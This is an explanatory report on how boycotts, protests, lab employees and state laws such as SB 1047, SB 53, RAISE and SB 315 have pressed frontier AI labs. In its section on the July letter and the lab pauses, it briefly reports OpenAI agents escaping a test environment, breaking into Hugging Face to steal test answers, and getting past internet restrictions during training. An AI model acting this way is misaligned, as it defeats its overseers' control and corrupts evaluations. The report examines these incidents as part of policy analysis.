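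On February 27, the Defense Department broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT then grew very quickly, though nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. QuitGPT claimed 700,000 pledges in February, but Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* could not verify that number. By early March it claimed 1.5 million participants, but Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) explains that this figure included people who had only shared a boycott message.

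App data are more reliable because they don't come from the campaign. Singh (2026), in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*, reported figures from the research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, US users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. Downloads fell by 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51% on Saturday, and another firm, Appfigures, estimated that they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

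The damage to OpenAI was probably smaller than these percentages make it sound. They compare one day with the next, and few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so even four times the usual number of deletions could be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. A third firm, Similarweb, cautioned that Claude's rise might also have other causes, according to Qazinform's *ChatGPT uninstalls jump nearly 300% after OpenAI military deal*.

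By June, ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly app users, faster than any app before it (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Its market share fell below 50% for the first time that month, but Hale, in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026), points to competition from Google's Gemini, which could have gained those users without any boycott.

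OpenAI changed the contract, or at least its published terms. On March 2 it added that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This restriction includes tracking people through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also states that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports a memo in which Altman conceded that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

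Outside criticism very likely sped up this change, since OpenAI reopened a deal it had announced three days earlier. It is much less clear that the boycott was responsible. OpenAI's own employees had publicly questioned the deal, and Altman's announcement was originally a message to staff, according to The Decoder. Pressure from ordinary staff would still be public influence, but it means customers weren't the only source of pressure. QuitGPT was also already running in the month before the deal, and OpenAI had not responded. That weakens the case that the boycott was responsible, though far fewer people were taking part then.

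OpenAI probably gave up very little by ruling out mass domestic surveillance, if its earlier statement was true. It had written that the department considered such surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. The wording also leaves room for argument, because the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and applies "consistent with applicable laws". The Intercept (2026) found that the company's explanations that week raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

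The protesters had asked for more than this, according to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’*. They wanted a public, legally binding promise to refuse any part in mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Altman announced no change on weapons, according to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026). The revised agreement was still unsigned on March 3, according to Axios reporting cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). OpenAI has published only extracts of the agreement, and the military uses the models on classified systems, so customers who came back because of the new terms cannot check whether the department is following them.

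Dana Fisher, a sociologist quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, argues that a few cancellations rarely sway a company but that enough of them can. Fewer may be needed once a company is listed on the stock market. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* argued in the spring that consumer hostility had not changed how the labs talked about AI, but that a listed company would have to show its shareholders growing revenue every quarter. Anthropic has been listed only since November and gained customers from this boycott, so the argument is still untested.

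### Hunger strikes and occupations

Other protesters have gone to the labs' offices and asked for changes to core decisions. On September 1, 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's building in San Francisco, taking electrolytes and vitamins but no calories. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop what they were doing immediately, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London.

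Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days. Pi and colleagues found no report that Anthropic had engaged in any dialogue, and they recorded the outcome as symbolic or none. Protesters have since become more disruptive. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours in August 2026, until 13 of them were removed.

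In September 2026, a year after the hunger strikes, several lab leaders called for a slower pace of AI development. This was closer to the strikers' demand than anything the labs had said during the strikes, but it is not evidence that the strikes worked. Much had changed in AI over that year, and the leaders had many other reasons to worry. A memo or an account from someone present at their discussions could show that the protests influenced them.

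Protest could still work indirectly. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on an online forum about AI safety, describes three ways public hostility might slow unsafe development. It makes people with more leverage, such as whistleblowers and journalists, more willing to act. It pushes companies to make promises that critics can later quote against them, even if the promises were insincere. And companies may become more careful if they expect trouble from a city council or a state attorney general. Most of the essay's examples come from other industries, such as oil, where companies advertised their environmental goals. The essay concedes that such promises can calm the public without changing much else.

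### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A campaign against Google tested the second of these mechanisms. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised governments that they would be publicly transparent about how they tested their most capable models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on April 3 that the company hadn't published a report because the release was "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that critics considered this a breach of Google's commitments.

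Google published a short model card, its name for such a report, in mid-April and a longer version on April 28. PauseAI's best-known action, an open letter signed by 60 British lawmakers, came four months later, on August 29. Nolan (2025) covered it the same day in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The letter came too late to have caused the release of the report it complained about. Press coverage in April might have caused it, but Google may also have planned to publish once the model was no longer experimental.

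The letter coincided with one small disclosure. PauseAI (2025) complained that Google had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. When TIME asked about the letter, Google said that the institute and other outside testers had examined the model, and that the institute had received it only after release. The timing is useful to know because the companies had promised in Seoul to assess risks before deployment. Google still said it was fulfilling its commitments.

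The lawmakers also wanted a timeline for future reports, and Google's later record on this is more encouraging. It published a model card for its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, the day it released the model in November 2025. But by then Google had signed a European code of practice on AI safety, and California had passed a law that would require a report with each new frontier model from January 2026. Google therefore had good reason to publish on time even if nobody had written to it. The campaign may have contributed to a procedural change, but there isn't enough public evidence to separate its effect from that of the new rules.

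PauseAI targeted DeepMind partly for convenience, because the company has its headquarters in London, where British lawmakers have the most influence. PauseAI did not target some rivals that had published even less about their tests. If labs learn that more reputable companies attract the complaints, such campaigns could encourage them to put appearances ahead of safety.

### What campaigns against other companies had

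Research on other industries suggests that the labs are difficult targets for protest. In *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied how protests against US companies between 1962 and 1990 affected share prices. Protests did more damage when they concerned workers or consumers and when they received more press coverage. They did less damage when the company had already been in the news a lot, probably because investors already knew a lot about it. Reporters write about the leading AI labs every day, so investors learn very little from one more demonstration.

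King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) looked at boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention and when their sales or reputation were already falling. QuitGPT attracted a lot of media attention, but it was boycotting one of the fastest-growing products in history, so OpenAI could expect to replace the customers it lost.

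The campaigns against cages for egg-laying hens show what success can look like. From about 2015, animal welfare groups pressed supermarkets, restaurant chains and food manufacturers to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Some groups negotiated politely, while others organised petitions and protests against companies that refused. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of this work, later counted almost 1,000 companies that had kept their promise, or 88% of those whose deadline had passed. Bollard had an interest in the result, and some US states had also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so the campaigns weren't the only cause. But they left a much better record than any campaign against an AI lab, because companies had made dated promises and outsiders could count how many had kept them.

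The egg campaigns could embarrass well-known brands. They asked companies to switch to a cheap alternative, and outsiders could check whether they had. ChatGPT and Google are at least as well known as any supermarket, so campaigns against AI labs differ mainly in how much the change would cost the company and how easily outsiders could check it.

| Demand | What agreeing costs the company | Whether outsiders can check |
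|---|---|---|
| Buy only cage-free eggs | A higher price for one ingredient | Yes, through audits and suppliers |
| Bring back GPT-4o | Computing power for an old model | Yes, immediately |
| Rule out domestic surveillance in the Pentagon contract | Little, if the department had no such plans | Hardly, because the work is classified |
| Publish a safety report with every release | Staff time and perhaps a short delay | Yes for the date, less so for the contents |
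| Pause frontier training | Possibly the company's place in the market | Only with access to the lab or its computing records |

A food company can estimate what cage-free eggs will cost and compare that with the cost of a long public fight. A lab can't put a similar limit on what a pause would cost. If it believes the leading company will win most of the market, falling six months behind could cost more than any boycott has yet threatened. A rival that keeps training would also gain from the pause, whereas a supermarket that switches to cage-free eggs loses little to a competitor that doesn't. A campaign against one company can't produce the agreement among all the labs that would reduce this problem.

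Campaigners need promises they can check, because a company can make a vague promise and then do nothing. They can check whether a lab published a named set of test results on the day of release, much as they can check whether a restaurant bought certified eggs by 2025. They can't do this with a general statement such as "We take safety seriously" or "We care about animals." If they want something more demanding, such as an independent audit before release, they would first have to specify who does the audit and what counts as passing. Animal welfare groups faced a similar problem with chicken breeds and persuaded companies to commit in advance to whatever breeds an independent certifier approved.

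The egg campaigns also mostly put pressure on the farms' large customers rather than on the farms. Those customers could change supplier without changing their own business. The closest equivalent for AI would be a campaign aimed at the banks, hospitals and software companies that pay for access to frontier models. These customers could refuse to buy a model without a full safety report, and a lab would find a few hundred of their contracts harder to replace than people who had deleted an app.

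## Do employees have more influence than the public?

Experienced researchers are even harder for a lab to replace than large customers. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals compete to hire them. When one resigns, the lab loses knowledge it can't quickly replace, and a competitor may gain it. Employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as which tests a team cut short to meet a deadline. They can share their doubts with people the lab wants to hire, because candidates ask friends who already work there.

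OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023. After the company's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Investors also wanted him back, so the staff weren't solely responsible, but no group of customers or voters has come close to deciding who runs a frontier lab. The staff also overruled the board that was supposed to hold the chief executive to account, and many of them hoped to sell shares in a deal that the crisis had put at risk.

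### Maven and Nimbus

Google's employees had won the best-known staff campaign five years earlier. Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under a contract called Project Maven. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. According to Gizmodo, Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

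The employee protest against Maven is a strong case of influence. Internal emails obtained by reporters showed that managers hoped Maven would lead to much larger military contracts, so Google would probably have continued the work if employees hadn't protested. But the company only had to let a small contract lapse, and other firms took over the work. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

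Employees had no such success with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government since 2021. In April 2024, protesting employees occupied Google offices in New York and California. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people within days, a total that rose to about 50 by the organisers' count. Israeli finance ministry officials had said in 2021 that the contract barred the companies from cutting off services because of a boycott, or from refusing to serve particular parts of the government.

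Google could therefore not have done what the protesters wanted without breaking its contract. Nimbus was also worth many times as much as Maven, and Google had cut 12,000 jobs the year before, so a threat to resign probably worried managers less. Two cases can't show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that employees should act before their company signs or renews a contract.

In early 2026, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging the companies not to loosen their limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies later signed agreements with the Pentagon, as Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported. Staff criticism may have helped improve the terms of OpenAI's deal,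 but it didn't stop either company from making one.

### The terms for leaving OpenAI

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. He also said OpenAI had been rewriting its exit paperwork for about a month. Piper then published company documents containing the threat and Altman's signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

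The exposure almost certainly caused this. If OpenAI really was rewriting its paperwork, that would explain why people who left later got better terms, but not why it released those who had already signed. The former employees knew about the terms, and Piper could prove that the terms existed. OpenAI gave up no product and little money, but the change allowed people who knew the company well to criticise it in public.

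Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for more in June 2024, in an open letter on the "right to warn". They argued that laws protecting whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing at their own workplace, mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI break no law. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they asked the labs to:

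- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that staff already had an anonymous hotline and several ways to reach their managers and the board. It also stressed the need to keep its technology confidential. It had dropped the ban on criticism two weeks earlier, so the other requests would have required more from it.

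Part of what the letter asked for is now law. The California law that requires a report with each new frontier model also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they warn the authorities, or a manager with the power to act, about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. But this protection doesn't cover telling a journalist or an outside safety group, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's exit terms.

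### From the July letter to the White House accord

Employees of rival labs acted together on a much larger scale in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. A week later, lab employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the following day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, later put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier lab staff.

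The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to the text published by Financial Express. They didn't ask any lab to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

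Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes a statement in which the company endorsed the letter's aim. Managers and staff were lobbying Washington together, so the letter is poor evidence that staff can influence managers. It may have made dissent safer, though, because employees who called for a slower pace could now point to Amodei's signature.

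On August 18, OpenAI announced the first of two pauses. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident, early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and the speed of the company's own research.

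Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He argued that the labs' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems.

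Senior staff who stayed in their jobs said similar things. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. On the day Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki had called for "extreme caution" in an essay published by OpenAI and warned that technical work and voluntary restraint would not be enough.

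Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but said this did not mean halting training. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and asked governments to seek a global arrangement. Altman agreed the same day and also promised to admit outside evaluators (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

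OpenAI's second pause followed another escape on September 20, when an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It announced this on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause ended on October 1. In the meantime, it also held back Astra 6.1 because the model failed internal safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

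On September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed an accord at the White House. It asks companies to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no penalties, and it is not clear who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

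### Why the labs slowed down

Only OpenAI's two pauses and the delay to Astra 6.1 changed core decisions, and safety failures explain them better than staff pressure does. The second pause began with a single training run that an agent had escaped from. The first pause probably began before the employees' letter could have had much effect. Altman said in late July that the Hugging Face breach had already forced OpenAI to pause training, and Condon dates that pause to July. OpenAI had also promised in its safety framework to halt development if a model reached the highest level of risk. According to Nolan, some outside experts thought the breach showed that a model had reached that level.

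The company gave this explanation itself, and outsiders can't check it. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported suspicions that labs might use safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly. But the pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, and investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. OpenAI also reported spending a lot on the new safeguards, and estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it.

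Employees must have played some part in these decisions, since somebody had to notice the escape and recommend stopping. But reporting faults is part of an engineer's job, and no published messages show that managers would otherwise have carried on.

There is slightly better evidence that Coxon's resignation affected Amodei's essay. Amodei published it within days, while people were still talking about what Coxon had written. But he gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was about staff: the growing role of AI in building AI, and the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic had already called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development in June, and Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July. Coxon may have changed when the essay came out or how urgent it sounded, but probably not its central argument.

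The labs may also have had financial and political motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was expected to follow. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst quoted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, thought the labs were presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and protecting themselves from smaller competitors. These motives could explain why executives gave speeches and wrote essays about danger, but they explain less well why OpenAI interrupted its own training when investors wanted faster growth. Anthropic's share prospectus also warned of existential risk, but a company selling shares has to disclose serious risks whatever its motives, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic was either sincere or trying to attract investors.

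The labs may also have wanted to write their own rules. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were proposing to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, not asking for more oversight from the centre. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it.

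The election, together with the incidents, best explains the accord. Trump had called fears about AI a hoax and had little reason to please researchers at Anthropic, but he signed five weeks before the midterms, when most voters favoured stricter rules. Eastland described the accord in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* as an attempt to avoid new regulation while responding to public concern. It required little change from the leading labs, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to work with outside evaluators.

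Staff are most likely to have influenced those earlier promises about evaluators. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, and some of its researchers had been pushing for closer work with outside safety groups. By early October, OpenAI had fired three of them.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni worked with other labs on preserving people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. All three had publicly criticised the state of AI safety, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

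Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and it provided no details and nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believed OpenAI had fired the three of them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Wang warned the remaining staff that they could be next.

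OpenAI gave a different account on October 9. It said its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter, and had found that they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length.

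The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the dismissals grew out of an investigation into leaks, which fits OpenAI's account. But a company can investigate a real leak and still treat a critic more harshly than it would treat others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI safety researcher, says this happened to him. OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said the company told him that a memo he had written about its security was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him a warning. Two disputed cases don't prove that OpenAI has a policy of treating critics more harshly, but OpenAI holds the evidence that could clear it, and it could show that evidence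 to an independent investigator without publishing it.

The researchers' parting letter asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. OpenAI told staff that it "strongly agreed" with these requests and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, objected that OpenAI would say so whether or not it meant it. The letter also asked for clear written rules on how staff may work with outside groups. Such rules would be a better test of whether OpenAI meant what it said, because employees could see whether the rules allowed the kind of contact Korbak described.

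Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious. An employee who can't tell which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid talking to outsiders at all. Most also have valuable shares to protect. Coxon's resignation brought his concerns to a large audience, but only employees who stay, such as Hubinger, can keep raising objections inside their company.

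Employees may also be losing their bargaining power. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. If agents take over most of the research, a mass resignation will hurt a lab less. The people who supervise the agents might become even harder to replace, but there would be few of them, and managers could choose them for their loyalty.

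### Do employees speak for the public?

Lab employees agree with the public on some things. Like most Americans, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" worried about the speed of AI development and about keeping it under human control. The OpenAI employees who objected to Greg Brockman's planned second donation to Leading the Future also sided with most voters.

But nobody elected these employees, and they differ from most voters in pay, education and what they stand to gain if their company succeeds. They campaign on extinction, surveillance and weapons much more than on electricity bills or lost jobs. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war. Employees also disagree with each other. If Wang's estimate is right, about nine in ten didn't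 sign the July letter, though some may have agreed with it.

Kokotajlo, who had advised Coxon before he resigned, told the Associated Press that the labs' talk of caution was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. If voters hear that the labs' own staff and executives are dealing with the problem, they may stop asking for laws. Employee pressure would then replace the public's demands with weaker ones that the companies find easier to accept. The July letter is open to this criticism because it asked for tools to slow AI down but left the decision to use them for later. The White House accord is a clearer case because it offered voluntary audits when voters wanted rules.

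Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that staff are most effective when they work with outsiders. Employees object inside the company and sometimes resign, investigative journalists uncover what the company has hidden, well-informed critics explain why it is wrong, and advocates make sure people hear about it. Wiblin thinks this works partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and partly because managers fear that staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep them and hire others. He also thinks this combined pressure can work within days, while a law may take years.

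The end of OpenAI's non-disparagement terms fits this argument. Kokotajlo refused to sign, Piper found the documents, and the company then had to answer to its own staff and to readers on social media. None of them could easily have done it alone. More recently, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of a draft federal bill after outside critics attacked it. Wiblin calls the record of such efforts "pretty remarkable" given the work put into them, but he is an advocate citing examples from memory, and nobody has counted the failures. The successes he cites mostly concern what a company says, signs or proposes, and none shows staff and outsiders together making a lab delay training a model.

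His argument does explain why the three dismissals matter beyond OpenAI. Voters depend on journalists and critics, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave it access and a researcher to talk to. If the next researcher in that job says as little as possible, the evaluator and everyone who relies on its report will learn less.

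## Can public demands reach the labs through legislatures and courts?

A law can require labs to give evaluators access, and a court can enforce that requirement after a company changes its mind. Campaigners have also used this route to pursue a more ambitious demand, that someone outside a lab should have the power to stop a dangerous model. In 2024, California's legislature became the first to pass a bill that included this demand.

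### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage.

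OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic offered support if legislators changed the text, and in August they made many of the changes it wanted. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and a provision for perjury charges over false statements. They also stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The amended bill kept the audits and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and both houses passed it by wide margins.

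Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model would operate in a high-risk setting. It is hard to tell how much lobbying contributed. Newsom had said at a technology conference that month that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, which was one of the opponents' main arguments. The argument had evidently reached him, but he may simply have agreed with it. Supporters' polls found large majorities for the bill, while a poll for the state's chamber of commerce described it differently and found more people against it than for it. Few Californians were following the fight closely, and in Culpepper's account, business usually wins under those conditions.

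Newsom asked a group of academics for an alternative, and in June 2025 they recommended disclosure, outside verification and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists the bill's main duties: large developers must publish safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments with the state in confidence and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 does not let the state block a release. An earlier version also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

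Campaigners sponsored both bills, and California would probably have had no frontier AI law without them. But the leading labs already published safety plans, so SB 53 added little to their burden and mainly made it harder for them to stop publishing them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature also tried to restrict releases. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) described the RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's signature, as a bill that would prohibit the release of high-risk models. Leading the Future was already running a multimillion-dollar campaign against the bill's lead sponsor, Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

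Illinois revived another part of SB 1047, the outside audits. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026 over the objections of a group tied to Andreessen Horowitz. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety policy.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
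|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | Removed before signing | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | Removed before passage | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. In an article reposted by SoylentNews, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said its requirements matched testing that leading labs already did voluntarily. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wanted other states to pass similar laws, apparently so that the company wouldn't face different rules in each. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, objected that companies would have to open sensitive systems to untested auditors who had no standards to work from. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, didn't think states should be doing this, but he thought Congress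 had left them no choice.

### The fight over preemption

Congress could still override all three laws through preemption. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the ban, which annoyed White House officials, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Campaign groups and state officials from both parties also fought it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates senators' opposition to the idea. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, and by November he was again arguing for a single national standard.

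President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The president can't repeal a state law, as the privacy group EPIC pointed out, but states can retreat before a court rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

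A White House letter may have been enough to stop an AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed a bill much like SB 53, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and that the bill could not be fixed. The bill then died in the Senate. It did not seem to hurt Fiefia with voters in his district. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he challenged a sitting senator in the June primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%.

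Congress rarely overrides state law without replacing it with a federal rule, according to a history of preemption by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Industries usually accept a federal rule when they fear it less than many state rules. Each new state law therefore gives safety campaigners more to bargain with. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the California, New York and Illinois laws, told Transformer that campaigners "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books."

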